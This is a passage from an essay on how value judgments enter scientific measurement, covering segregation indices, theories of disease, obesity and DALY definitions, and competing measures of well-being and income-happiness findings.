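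Rima Wilkes and John Iceland applied the definition to the 2000 census in *Hypersegregation in the twenty-first century* (2004). They calculated 19 of the 20 indices to catch any result that depended on a single index. For the final analysis, they used one index per dimension. Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, and in six of these the scores were above 0.6 on all five dimensions. Hispanic residents were hypersegregated in two areas, and Asian and Native American residents in none.

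That is a mixed claim, and Risjord and colleagues ask whether the evils of segregation could have helped to justify it through the choice of indices, the census counts or the arithmetic. The arithmetic does not require values. The values of the people who ran the census probably affected the counts in some way, but their methods did not use the concept of hypersegregation. Wilkes and Iceland chose their indices because they were easy to interpret and because earlier researchers had recommended them.

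They also argue that the values *should* play no part. If concern about segregation leads a researcher to the most reliable index, it adds nothing, because reliability is already a good enough reason to choose that index. If it leads to a less reliable index, it makes the study worse.

This argument needs there to be a fact about which index is more reliable, and sometimes there may not be one. Suppose 200 minority residents move from neighbourhood 1, where 75% of people belong to the minority, to neighbourhood 2, where 29% do. Many people would say that the area has become less segregated. But D is still 0.65, because both neighbourhoods have more than their share of minority residents, and D changes only when people move between a neighbourhood with more than its share and one with less. According to the Census Bureau's *Measurement of Segregation by the U.S. Bureau of the Census*, this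 is one of the flaws that led David James and Karl Taeuber to recommend the Atkinson index in 1985. With u_i for x_i/X and v_i for y_i/Y, it is

A = 1 − (Σ u_i^b v_i^(1−b))^(1/(1−b)).

With b set to 0.5, the move lowers A from 0.50 to 0.48. But the researcher has to choose b, a weight between 0 and 1. A low b gives more weight to neighbourhoods where the minority is under-represented, and a high b to those where it is over-represented. The Census Bureau used 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which give values of A of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.72 for the invented area before anybody moves. The best b seems to depend on whether it is worse for people to be crowded into some neighbourhoods or kept out of others, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer that without thinking about the harms.

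Massey and Denton replied on practical grounds that the Atkinson and dissimilarity indices are highly correlated and usually lead to the same conclusions, and that a family of indices with different weights makes studies hard to compare. Risjord and colleagues could add that choosing b makes the definition of evenness more precise, so it belongs to the stage where they already allow values. That keeps testing impartial, but it also makes the line between definition and indicator less clear than they suggest, because a choice that looks like a technical detail of measurement can complete the definition. For example, the definition of hypersegregation includes a cut-off of 0.6 on particular indices, so researchers who swap an index may change which cities count as hypersegregated.

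If the definition stays fixed, researchers can track the count over time. Massey and Tannen's *A Research Note on Trends in Black Hypersegregation* used the same set of metropolitan areas and found that the number of hypersegregated ones fell by about half between 1970 and 2010. CityLab's *America Has Half as Many Hypersegregated Metros as It Did in 1970* (2015) reports a fall from 40 to 21. But the degree of segregation within hypersegregated areas changed very little. An area that slips from 0.61 to 0.59 on one dimension can drop off the list while life there stays much the same. People who disagree about how bad segregation is can accept all of these figures, though a reader who hears only that hypersegregation has halved may overestimate the improvement.

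### Values as evidence

Heather Douglas is one of the best-known critics of the value-free ideal, but she does not allow values to serve as evidence. In her 2009 book she distinguishes two roles for values. They play a direct role when they are reasons for a decision in their own right, as when scientists work on malaria because they want to help poor countries. They play an indirect role when scientists use them to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, given how bad a mistake would be. Douglas allows both roles when scientists choose topics, protect research animals or decide what to publish, but only the indirect role when they interpret data and accept theories.

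Lewens illustrates this with a scientist who has to say whether a stretch of coast will collapse into the sea within five years. If the scientist wrongly predicts a collapse, people leave their homes needlessly, and if the scientist wrongly rules one out, people may be hurt. Both harms bear on how much evidence to require, but neither makes a collapse any more or less likely. As Douglas puts it, "wishing does not make it so". In the notation used earlier for inductive risk, values can change the threshold a/(a + b) but not the probability p.

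The distinction is not clear-cut. Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, shows that it can be read as a point about logic, about the attitudes scientists take to claims, or about the consequences of accepting them. Lewens adds that ethical decisions also come up during an experiment, for instance when something goes wrong and the researcher has to decide whether to put the animals down. He takes the core of Douglas's view to be that values are never evidence that a scientific hypothesis is true. Elliott and David Willmes made a similar claim in 2013, when they wrote that ethical values are irrelevant to the question of whether to believe a hypothesis. That claim is in tension with Elliott's later statement about thick concepts.

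Lewens objects that a value judgment needn't be a wish. "I want to use rats, so using rats is justified" is a terrible argument. But someone who defends an experiment on rats by citing the urgent need for a vaccine and how little the animals will suffer has offered relevant reasons, which other people can challenge. The cuteness of the rats, by contrast, would be irrelevant. Ethical arguments therefore have standards, as empirical ones do. If mixed claims are partly evaluative, we might expect good ethical arguments to be part of the case for them.

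Lewens himself sets out a good answer that a defender of Douglas could give. As the COVID-19 count showed, a claim can be mixed on Alexandrova's definition and still be purely descriptive. In such cases, values influence how the claim's terms are defined before testing starts.

But sometimes scientists do research to find the right definition. Lewens's example is a 2012 paper in which conservation biologists recommend one definition of a species over another because it would do more to protect biodiversity. The benefits to conservation are a direct reason for that paper's conclusion. Massey and Denton's work seems to fit the same pattern, although Lewens doesn't discuss it. They defended their definition of hypersegregation, in a scientific journal, partly by arguing that the dimensions do more harm when they occur together than each does separately, so part of their reason for the conclusion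 is a claim about what is bad for people.

One could reply, much as Peters does, that arguing for a definition isn't science. Lewens points out that salaried scientists wrote the conservation paper and a scientific journal published it. If "science" just means work that uses purely empirical evidence, then the ban on values as evidence is true by definition and uninformative. This seems right, but the disagreement is partly about the word "science". It still matters in practice, because a referee can ask the authors to defend a definition if choosing it is part of the science, but this may be nobody's job if the choice comes before the science.

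Lewens's argument also doesn't apply to the count of 29. The harms of segregation can support using the concept of hypersegregation, but they aren't evidence that Black residents of a particular city score 0.6 on four dimensions. So Lewens and Risjord and colleagues can both be right, because they are discussing how different claims are justified.

### After the definition is fixed

Given the 1989 definition, the same indices and the 2000 census, people who think segregation is a great evil and people who don't care about it should count the same number of hypersegregated areas. Anyone who gets 35 has made a mistake, whatever their politics. Nagel, Douglas, Lewens and Alexandrova can all accept this. So can Elliott, if assessing a hypothesis includes defending the definitions in it. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the ‘value-laden turn’*, wants scientists to minimise the influence of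 such values when they accept or reject claims, without excluding it altogether, which is also compatible with an impartial count.

It does matter whether researchers fix the definition before they see the results. Wilkes and Iceland used one that other people had published more than a decade earlier. Suppose a team tries three definitions of poverty on its grant data and reports the one on which poverty fell. If the grant did nothing, and the three tests were independent with a 5% false positive rate each, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Definitions of poverty overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Even if each test were impartial, the team would have chosen which result to report according to its wishes.

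The definition also mustn't settle the question by itself. Anderson requires a study to leave a fair chance for the evidence to go against the hypothesis. If a team counted "receives a regular income from the state" as part of well-being, the grant would improve that part of well-being whatever else it did.

Within those limits, the choice of definition still needs a defence. Anyone defining hypersegregation has to say what is bad about living in a hypersegregated place, and how bad it has to be before the word applies. A person with different politics can answer differently and start a different study. Risjord and colleagues say that such a person may reject the original study's relevance to their concerns, but that this doesn't entitle them to reject its answer.

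## Health and disease

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether disease is a thick concept. On one view, having a disease just means having a body part that works badly. Whether a kidney filters blood properly is a question for physiology, whatever anyone thinks of kidney failure. If this view is right, "the drug reduced disease" isn't a mixed claim, and an AI researcher could count the sick without making value judgments. The disagreement matters for statistics because a change of definition can multiply the number of people who count as having a disease.

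### Three accounts of disease

The American philosopher Christopher Boorse has defended the factual view since 1975. On his biostatistical theory, health is normal functioning, and it takes three steps to decide whether someone has a disease:

1. Find the function of a body part or process, which is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction. The heart's function is to pump blood.
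2. Compare how well the part works with how well it works in a reference class, a group of people of the same age and sex. (Early versions of the theory added race.)
3. If it falls below some cut-off under the group's average, it is diseased.

Boorse admits that the cut-off is a convention, but he thinks the rest is biology. Calling something a disease, in his sense, doesn't imply that it is bad or needs treatment. Nobody is completely free of pathology on this theory, because even one dead cell counts as pathological.

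Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, objects to the second step. The theory needs reference classes because a testosterone level that is normal in men is a sign of disease in women. But if heavy drinkers had a class of their own, their damaged livers would be typical of it, and therefore healthy. Boorse can't exclude that class on the grounds that heavy drinking causes disease, since he would then be using the idea of disease to define disease. He describes a proper reference class as a natural group with a uniform design. Kingma replies that people with Down's syndrome also occur in nature, resemble one another and owe the resemblance to their genes.

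Kingma then imagines a rival theory that adds sexual orientation to age and sex. On Boorse's theory homosexuality is a disease, because it interferes with the reproductive function typical of men. On the rival theory it isn't, because gay men function as gay men typically do. No fact about gay men shows which theory is right. Boorse replies to objections of this kind that preferring wood to concrete for a house is a value judgment, but that doesn't make "wood" an evaluative concept. Kingma accepts this, but answers that anyone who chooses between the two theories has already decided whether homosexuality is a disease, so they can't use Boorse's theory to settle the question. This seems right. Like the researchers who count hypersegregated cities, Boorse needs no values once somebody has fixed the definition.

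Boorse also replied that doctors do use age and sex, and that the rival theories exist only in philosophers' minds. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, tests this on a common disease of the bones. The World Health Organization's definition compares a patient's bone density with that of young women:

T = (patient's density − mean density of young women) / standard deviation among young women.

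A patient with a T-score of −2.5 or lower has osteoporosis. Suppose the average 80-year-old woman scores −2 (an invented figure). An 80-year-old woman who scores −2.6 then has osteoporosis, although she is close to the average for her age and Boorse's theory would probably class her bones as healthy. Doctors compare older women with young women because they want to predict fractures, and old bones break easily even when they are typical for their age. They also compare older men with young women, so that men and women with the same fracture risk receive the same diagnosis. By this definition, 22 million women and 5.5 million men in the European Union had osteoporosis in 2010.

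Boorse suggests that old age may not be a stage in the human design, in which case young adults are the right comparison for everyone, including older women. As he admits, menopause would then be a disease too, which doctors don't accept. His suggestion also doesn't explain why doctors compare men with women. Children's bones raise a similar problem. According to *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024), doctors adjust the comparison group for children by using what they already know about health and disease, which is the circularity that Kingma described.

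Jerome Wakefield, who writes mainly about psychiatry, agrees with Boorse that a disorder requires a dysfunction. In *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, Wakefield (2014) adds a second condition, that the dysfunction harms the person. He treats dysfunction as a matter of fact and harm as a value judgment. He argues that doctors see a dysfunction in some people without regarding them as having a disorder. His examples include people with situs inversus totalis, whose organs are arranged as a mirror image of the usual pattern, and healthy carriers, who have an infection but no symptoms.

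Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, replies that mirror-image organs work normally and that medicine does classify the carrier state as a disorder. Medical textbooks also describe many diseases that do not harm many of the people who have them, such as unnoticed athlete's foot. Boorse seems to be right about textbooks, but clinicians may use the same words differently.

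Estimates of how common emphysema is depend heavily on how the disease is defined. Pathologists define it by damage to the air spaces in the lungs, and on that definition as much as half the population has it, mostly without symptoms. A US survey found a prevalence of only 1.8%, because it counted adults who had ever been told by a health worker that they had emphysema.

Wakefield takes the function of a part to be whatever natural selection designed it to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* points out how difficult it is to show that selection designed a given mechanism at all. Some structures may be by-products that selection never favoured. On Wakefield's account, such a structure can't malfunction, so it can't be diseased except through its effects on other parts. Doctors make diagnoses without first settling these questions.

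Normativists hold that when we call a condition a disease, we judge that it is bad and attribute it to a bodily process. On their view, we call the process abnormal because of the harm it causes, and biology alone could not have told us that it was malfunctioning. They cite past diagnoses as support. The physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved Americans who ran away suffered from a disease, "drapetomania", and the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. Naturalists, as philosophers call Boorse's side, reply that in these cases doctors' values led them to see malfunctions where there were none.

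People can be badly off without being ill, for example by being poor or having no sense of humour, and normativists struggle to say what makes some ways of being badly off medical. Defining diseases as the conditions doctors treat doesn't help much, because doctors also prescribe contraceptives to healthy people. John Harris suggested that a disorder is a harmful condition that emergency staff would be negligent not to remedy if they could. Taken literally, this would oblige them to teach immigrants the local language. Glackin, another normativist, answers that it is enough to say that treating certain conditions as medical is morally right. That is consistent, but it doesn't explain why we look for a bodily malfunction when someone is ill and not when they are poor.

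### Is deafness a disorder?

The three accounts come apart over people who are deaf from birth. On Boorse's theory their deafness is a disease, because ears that can't hear fall below the norm for any age and sex. Wakefield can accept the dysfunction, but would call it a disorder only if it harms the person. Normativists also need to know whether it is bad to be deaf. Many Deaf activists deny that it is. (Writers use a capital letter for people who belong to a signing community.)

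Cooper (2007), in *Can it be a good thing to be deaf?*, argues that there is no quick way to answer the title's question. Deaf people can report what their lives are like, but nobody has been born both deaf and hearing, so nobody can compare the two. People who choose cochlear implants are probably unhappier about deafness than those who don't, so their views may not be typical. Showing that deafness is a dysfunction wouldn't settle the question either, because natural selection may favour traits that are bad for the people who have them, and some dysfunctions may be harmless.

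Cooper goes through the advantages and disadvantages of being deaf. Deaf people never hear music, but they may become more sensitive to sights and vibrations, and someone who lives between a railway and a school may be glad not to hear. It would be a disadvantage of being deaf if sign languages turned out to be poorer than spoken ones, but not an advantage if they turned out to be richer, since hearing people can also learn to sign. Deaf people can usually talk easily only to a small community. Cooper counts this as a slight disadvantage even for those who like small communities, because it leaves them with fewer options.

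How much being deaf matters depends on where a person lives, because there have been communities where everyone could sign. In Cooper's view, a deaf child has trouble communicating both because the child can't hear and because the parents can't sign. Either side could in principle change, and saying which should is a political claim. She concludes that being deaf is plausibly a good thing for some deaf people and not for others.

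If harm decides what counts as a disorder, two people with identical hearing tests may differ in whether they have one, since one might care more about music. The number of disorders could also fall because the neighbours learned to sign. A health survey would be very hard to run on that basis, so researchers usually count people whose hearing is below a threshold, much as Boorse would. Readers who see the result under the heading "disorders" may assume that all these people are worse off, which doesn't follow on Boorse's theory.

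### Why more data would not settle it

Perhaps Boorse only lacked the data to find the reference classes. A hospital system might train a model on the records of ten million people and use it to find them, instead of having philosophers choose them.

In supervised learning, the model learns from examples that somebody has already labelled, here as healthy or diseased. It could become very good at reproducing those labels. But the labels already depend on the concept of disease that the model was supposed to discover, so the argument is circular in the way Kingma described.

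In unsupervised learning, the model gets no labels and groups people who resemble one another. It might find young women, heavy drinkers and people with diabetes. Somebody still has to judge that being typical of the first group is healthy and being typical of the other two is not. The groups also depend on what the records contain. Doctors record what they think is worth measuring, and medicine has neglected some conditions that affect only women, such as endometriosis. Choosing the variables at random doesn't solve this, because people chose the pool they are drawn from.

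This argument is about what data could show in principle, and it doesn't count against using such models to measure how well livers or hearts work. Naturalists could also reply that one set of classes is preferable to another because it explains more, as scientists do with other theories. Paul Griffiths and John Matthewson, for instance, want to base reference classes on life history theory, the part of evolutionary biology that deals with how organisms grow, reproduce and age. That might provide a scientific reason to separate the old from the young but not heavy drinkers from everyone else. Doctors could still use other classes, and with osteoporosis they have preferred the ones that predict fractures.

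### Obesity with and without illness

Obesity is a current case in which doctors disagree about where illness begins. In January 2025 a commission of 58 experts proposed a new definition. *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (2025) describes obesity as excess body fat. To confirm it, doctors should measure the fat directly or combine BMI with another measure, such as waist circumference, though they can take it for granted at a BMI above 40. The commission then divides people with obesity into two groups:

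- In **clinical obesity**, the excess fat has impaired organs or tissues, or substantially limits everyday activities such as bathing and dressing. The commission calls this an illness.
- In **preclinical obesity**, the other organs and tissues still work normally, though the person usually has a higher risk of later disease. The commission counts this as health.

Under the commission's definition, therefore, "Tom is obese and perfectly healthy" is not a contradiction. The commissioners acknowledge that risk can rise continuously as people get fatter, and they draw the line "for clinical and policy-related purposes". Unlike Boorse, they don't present the line as a biological fact.

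The proposal changes who has obesity as well as who is ill with it. Muniyappa, Chukir and colleagues (2026), in *Defining disease or delaying care?*, an appraisal for the Endocrine Society, compare estimates from several large datasets:

| Dataset | Obese by BMI alone | Obese with the additional measures |
|---|---|---|
| NHANES, a US health survey, ages 20 to 59 | 39.7% | 39.1% |
| All of Us, a US research programme | 42.9% | 68.6% |
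| UK Biobank, a UK research cohort | 24.4% | 33.1% in one analysis, 67.8% in another |

The NHANES analysis tested whether people with a high BMI had excess fat. Nearly all of them (98.4%) did, so the figure barely changed. In All of Us, researchers also counted people with a lower BMI whose waist or other measurements were too high, and this added about a quarter of the participants to the count. Muniyappa and colleagues note that the size of this extra group depends entirely on the cut-offs. Different cut-offs or rules may also explain why two analyses of UK Biobank gave such different results.

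At the same time, some people with a BMI over 30 no longer count as ill under the commission's division. Muniyappa and colleagues describe a woman of 42 with a lot of fat around her waist, normal test results and no physical limitations. She has preclinical obesity. If her doctor orders a sleep study and finds sleep apnoea caused by her weight, she has clinical obesity. The number of people counted as ill will therefore rise wherever doctors run more tests. Type 2 diabetes does not count towards a diagnosis of clinical obesity, because the commission left it off the list of organ dysfunctions that obesity causes.

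Muniyappa and colleagues also think the commission's approach is inconsistent with the rest of medicine. In All of Us, people with preclinical obesity had cardiovascular events at a 40% higher rate than people with neither obesity nor organ dysfunction. Mildly raised blood pressure increases that rate by about 38%, and American guidelines have called it stage 1 hypertension since 2017. But people in All of Us with organ dysfunction and no obesity died at 2.82 times the rate of people with neither, and people with clinical obesity died at 2.71 times that rate. This suggests that organ dysfunction accounts for much of the danger, which gives the commission a reason to focus on it.

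Both sides accept that health risk rises with body fat, but they disagree partly about the effects of the label "preclinical". Muniyappa and colleagues fear that insurers will read it as "not urgent" and refuse to pay for treatment. The commission wants health systems to give priority to people who are already ill, while offering everyone else counselling, monitoring and, where appropriate, treatment to reduce their risk. Studies could show whether insurers refuse to pay, but not how to weigh delayed treatment for people who are already ill against delayed treatment for those who are not.

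### The disability-adjusted life year

Governments also want to compare diseases with one another, including those that kill and those that don't. The usual measure is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which stands for one lost year of healthy life:

DALY = YLL + YLD.

YLL, years of life lost, is the number of deaths multiplied by the years each person had remaining. YLD, years lived with disability, is the number of people with a condition multiplied by its disability weight, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as being dead). If a disease kills 100 people with 30 years remaining and another 20,000 people live with it for a year at a weight of 0.1, its burden is 3,000 YLL + 2,000 YLD = 5,000 DALYs.

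Even estimating how many years a person had left involves a value judgment. The Global Burden of Disease study, which publishes the best-known estimates of years lost to early death, uses one standard life expectancy for the whole world. A death at 30 therefore counts the same in a country where most people die at 60 as in one where they die at 85. This treats people equally, but it overstates how long many of them would have lived.

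Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, who developed the measure in the 1990s, also gave less weight to years further in the future. With a continuous discount rate r, a death with L years remaining counts

(1 − e^(−rL)) / r.

| Years remaining | No discounting | Discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 27.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 15.0 |
| Ratio | 3 | 1.85 |

Discounting can reverse a decision. Suppose one programme would save 10 people with 60 years remaining, and another 25 people with 20 years remaining. The first saves more years of life without discounting (600 against 500), but the second saves more at a discount rate of 3% (376 against 278). Economists who favour discounting point out that if we discount costs but not health, a programme always looks like better value when we postpone it. Opponents reply that a year of someone's life isn't worth less because it comes later.

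The original DALY also had age weights. A year of life at 25 counted for about 1.5, and a year at 5 or at 70 for about 0.7, partly because other people depend on young adults. The Global Burden of Disease team dropped both discounting and age weights in its 2010 estimates, published in December 2012, and the World Health Organization did the same in its 2013 estimates. Readers comparing older and newer figures may mistake this change in method for a change in people's health.

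Using disability weights requires assuming that a single number can express how bad a condition is, that this number is the same for everyone with the condition, and that ten people living for a year at a weight of 0.1 lose as much as one person who dies a year early. Health professionals set the first weights by judging trade-offs between groups of patients. Since the 2010 estimates, the weights have come mainly from surveys of the public, in which people read short descriptions of two individuals and say which one is healthier. The weights therefore reflect how the public judges a described condition, and people who live with it may judge it differently.

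The disability weight for complete hearing loss was 0.033 in the 2010 estimates and 0.215 in the 2013 estimates. Between the two, the researchers rewrote the description of the condition to mention difficulties in communicating and the loneliness that can result. For a million deaf people, the estimated burden rises from 33,000 to 215,000 DALYs a year with no change in their hearing. Cooper traces problems of this kind partly to hearing people who can't sign, but the newer weight counts them entirely as effects of deafness.

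### Language models in health economics

Health economists combine such weights with costs and probabilities in models that estimate whether a treatment is worth its price. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, 2025), by a working group of the professional society ISPOR, describes how the field uses large language models to screen abstracts for systematic reviews, help automate meta-analyses, estimate parameters for economic models, and turn health records and images into data that researchers can analyse. It warns about invented content and inaccurate data and calls for humans to oversee the work. Agencies such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on what the health service should pay for, have issued their own guidance.

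None of the uses they name is producing health-state values, such as disability weights or similar numbers that economists use to value life with a condition. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, since they give examples rather than a complete list, and estimating parameters could easily come to include it. An LLM that builds an economic model unattended needs a value for every health state in it. When the literature has none, the LLM could ask for help or leave a gap, but it could also supply a plausible number that isn't based on any survey responses.

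Fleurence and colleagues propose that authors report on ten aspects of their use of LLMs, including accuracy and robustness. They suggest checking accuracy against human benchmarks or expert review, which works well for tasks such as extracting trial results, but it is less clear what would make a health-state value accurate. If an LLM gave deafness a weight of 0.2, that would match the 2013 survey but be six times too high by the 2010 one. Their guidelines include checking whether a report describes all the assumptions of an economic model, so a careful author would have to list the weights and could say where they came from.

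### What an AI researcher would probably measure

The choices in the table below are inferences from which data are easiest to obtain and which conventions are most common, not experimental results.

| Task | Likely measure | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Count people with obesity | BMI of 30 or more | Size marks the condition, whether or not the person's organs work well |
| Count people with emphysema | Answers to "has a doctor ever told you...?" | Only people who have seen a doctor and received the diagnosis count |
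| Count people with osteoporosis | T-score of −2.5 or lower | Bones that are typical for an 80-year-old can be diseased |
| Compare the burden of diseases | Published DALYs | Future years count in full, and the public's view of a condition sets its weight |

Simon Griffin, a professor of general practice at Cambridge, provides some independent support for the inference about BMI. He says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to global commission on obesity diagnosis* that general practices rarely measure waists and hips, so medical records don't contain those figures. An AI researcher working from records could hardly apply the commission's definition even if it preferred it. With a survey such as NHANES, which does measure waists, it could choose whether to use that definition.

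The second row could mislead readers about the cash grant described at the beginning. If families spend some of the money on doctor visits that reveal emphysema they already had, the share of people with a diagnosis goes up. An AI researcher that uses the survey question would then report that the grant increased lung disease, even though a pathologist who examined the same lungs before and after would find no change.

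## Well-being

The families in the grant districts might be healthier two years later and still not have better lives. Researchers use "well-being" to mean how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about what well-being consists of, but psychologists and economists have started measuring it anyway.

### Three theories and their measures

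Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want, although most count only some desires, such as the deepest ones. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they want them. Eudaimonists, who follow Aristotle, often have a similar list, but they think these things are good for people because they fulfil human nature.

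Suppose a mother in one of the grant districts uses the money to train as a nurse. For two years she is tired and anxious most days and hardly sees her friends, but she has always wanted to be a nurse. A hedonist would probably say her life has got worse, and a desire theorist that it has got better. An objective list theorist would have to weigh what she has learned against the harm to her friendships.

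Alexandrova (2017), in *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, sets out the measures that each field uses beside the theory it seems to assume. In simplified form, the matches look like this:

| Theory | Closest measures | What people report or researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Momentary feeling | How good or bad someone feels right now, or felt yesterday |
| Desire satisfaction | Life satisfaction; in economics, income and spending | How satisfied someone is with life overall, or how much they can buy |
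| Objective list | Flourishing scales; the Human Development Index | Relationships, purpose and character, or a country's schooling, income and life expectancy |

Life satisfaction is a poor measure of well-being as desire theorists understand it. They care about whether people get what they want, but satisfaction questions measure how people feel about what they think they have. A man whose business partner is secretly robbing him may answer 9 out of 10. Income also fits desire theory badly, because people want many things that money can't buy. On flourishing scales, people usually rate their own relationships or sense of purpose, so the scales record opinions about the items on an objective list. Alexandrova names no theory for the quality-of-life questionnaires that doctors give to patients or for the indexes of child well-being, and it often isn't clear which theory is supposed to justify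 them.

The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Alexandrova describes a randomised UK trial that gave poor single mothers job training and extra income. She reports that greater expectations at work and earning power lowered their subjective well-being. An economist who measured well-being by earning power would presumably have called the programme a success.

### Income and happiness

The best-known dispute of this kind is about whether money makes people happier. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup telephone survey conducted in the United States in 2008 and 2009. For life evaluation, people placed themselves on an imaginary ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). For emotional well-being, they answered yes-or-no questions about the previous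 day, such as whether they had felt enjoyment, worry or sadness for a lot of the day.

Scores on the ladder rose steadily with the logarithm of income, which means roughly that

W = a + b ln(y),

where W is the average score, y is household income, and a and b are constants. Doubling y adds b ln 2 whatever the starting point, so the step from $20,000 to $40,000 goes with the same rise as the step from $100,000 to $200,000. Emotional well-being rose with income too, but only up to about $75,000. People with more than $120,000 stood 0.23 points higher on the ladder than people with $90,000 to $120,000, while the shares reporting positive emotions in the two groups differed by about a third of a percentage point.

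The two measures also differed in how strongly they were related to circumstances other than income. Kahneman and Deaton compared the effect of each circumstance with that of a high income, which they defined as at least $4,000 a month. A college degree was associated with a rise on the ladder about half as large as that for a high income, but with almost no change in positive emotions. Spending the previous day alone was associated with a fall in positive emotions seven times as large as the gain for a high income, while the fall on the ladder was only three-quarters as large as the high-income gain. Part of this difference is due to timing, since the questions about emotions and about being alone both covered the previous day. A government might therefore give priority to reducing loneliness if it wanted people to feel better, or to building colleges if it wanted higher ladder scores.

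*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) reports no plateau in well-being as income rises. Phones prompted 33,391 employed American adults at random moments to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". They gave 1,725,994 reports, or about 52 each. The slope of feeling against log income was almost the same below $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110). Life satisfaction also rose in a straight line with log income. The participants volunteered and weren't a representative sample, although their incomes were distributed much like those in the US census.

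Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked on the disagreement together, without Deaton and with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed the phone data, looking at more than averages. They ranked the people in each income band from least happy to happiest and compared the same position in the ranking across bands. At the 15% mark, near the unhappy end, happiness rose quickly up to $100,000 and then nearly stopped rising, with a slope of 1.90 below that income and 0.34 above it. In the middle it rose steadily. At the 85% mark it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

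The plateau exists, but only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. The 2010 study found it for everybody because it asked yes-or-no questions. In the top income groups, the average score for positive emotions was 89% of the maximum, so happy people could not report being even happier. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this with a memory test for dementia that nearly all healthy old people pass, and which therefore can't tell a good memory from an excellent one. In their view, Kahneman and Deaton would have reached the right conclusion if they had called their variable "unhappiness".

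All of these differences are small. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the typical person with $15,000. They are also differences between people at one time, so they don't show that giving someone money would make them happier.

### Which disagreements more data could settle

The dispute about the plateau was over data. Both sides agreed that they had tried to measure emotional well-being and that asking people in the moment was the best way to do it. In Adcock and Collier's terms, they shared a systematized concept, and one of their indicators was faulty. Better measurement and a closer look at the distribution mostly resolved the dispute. Some factual disagreement remains. According to *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy*, researchers who used the American Time Use Survey found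 no relationship between income and daily happiness.

Feelings and the ladder reflect different concepts of well-being. Even in Killingsworth's data, where life satisfaction and momentary feeling both rise with income, their correlations with log income are 0.17 and 0.09 respectively. Another million phone reports would make these estimates more precise, but wouldn't settle which measure a government should care about. Kahneman and Deaton raise this question and take no position on whether such measures should guide policy at all.

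Researchers who agree on the concept and the data must still choose which finding to emphasise. "Happiness keeps rising with income" is true of the average, and "money stops helping the unhappiest people at about $100,000" is a fair summary of the bottom of the same distribution, as long as "helping" doesn't imply cause. Which one they put in the abstract depends partly on whether they care more about the average person or about misery. Kahneman and Deaton note that reducing suffering is likely to raise fewer objections as a policy goal than making happy people happier. An AI researcher that reports means, as is usual, would favour the average without having considered the question.

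### Does everyone need the same theory?

Alexandrova thinks it is a mistake to look for one theory of well-being that serves every purpose. For example, if a close friend asks Mo how he is doing, a good answer covers everything important in his life, but if his family doctor asks at a check-up, the question is about his health. Scientists, like the doctor, usually ask a narrower question. A teacher assessing a toddler recently adopted from a poor orphanage wants to know whether he is still malnourished, and whether he is learning to trust people and to play. It may not matter yet whether he is trying to communicate, as many toddlers do.

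The standard theories don't help this teacher much. Apart from hedonism, Alexandrova says, they describe an ideal rational adult. A small child has few considered desires to satisfy, and hedonism misses the importance of growing and exploring. She and Ramesh Raghavan, a public health scientist, therefore developed a separate account, on which children do well when they are becoming able to live as adults and their childhood is also good in itself. Different things matter for a patient. QUALEFFO, a questionnaire for people with osteoporosis, covers problems such as back pain and trouble getting dressed, and it would be useless for assessing the toddler.

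Alexandrova calls accounts of this kind mid-level theories. Each one covers a kind of person in a kind of situation, such as children in care or people with dementia. The big philosophical theories supply ideas for mid-level theories, which in turn justify the constructs that scientists measure. ("Construct" is the psychologists' word for roughly what Adcock and Collier call a systematized concept.)

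Besser, a philosopher, raises two doubts in a review of Alexandrova's book, *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*. If hedonism is wrong about children, that may be a reason to think it is simply wrong, not just unsuitable for one purpose. And if the big theories don't justify the mid-level ones, it isn't clear what the big theories are for. A hedonist could also accept all the examples and say that well-being is the same thing in each, even though the questionnaires differ. Perhaps the doctor asks about health because that is the part of Mo's well-being a doctor can affect, and the teacher asks about play because children who play will feel better for the rest of their lives.

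Both sides would then use the same questionnaires, so the dispute may not matter for a single study. It matters when someone has to compare groups. For example, a health ministry that divides its budget between children's homes and dementia care would want to know where the money does more good. A hedonist can at least say what would count as an answer. On Alexandrova's view, the two services may be improving different things that are both called "well-being", and the ministry would have to weigh them as it weighs other political priorities.

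### Validating questionnaires against questionnaires

Psychologists test questionnaires by a procedure called psychometric validation. They give a set of questions to many people, use statistics to check that the answers are consistent with one another, and then check that the total score correlates with other things it should correlate with.

Alexandrova accepts that a good measure should behave as our background knowledge about well-being would lead us to expect. But in *Is Well-being a Number?*, she objects that researchers leave philosophical arguments about what well-being is out of this knowledge because they consider them unscientific, and mostly test questionnaires against other similar questionnaires or against behaviour that is easy to observe. If a new life satisfaction scale correlates at 0.8 with an old one (an invented figure), the two probably measure much the same thing, but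 the correlation can't show that this thing is well-being. In her view, testing questionnaires this way turns a question about values into a technical one and so hides the value judgment.

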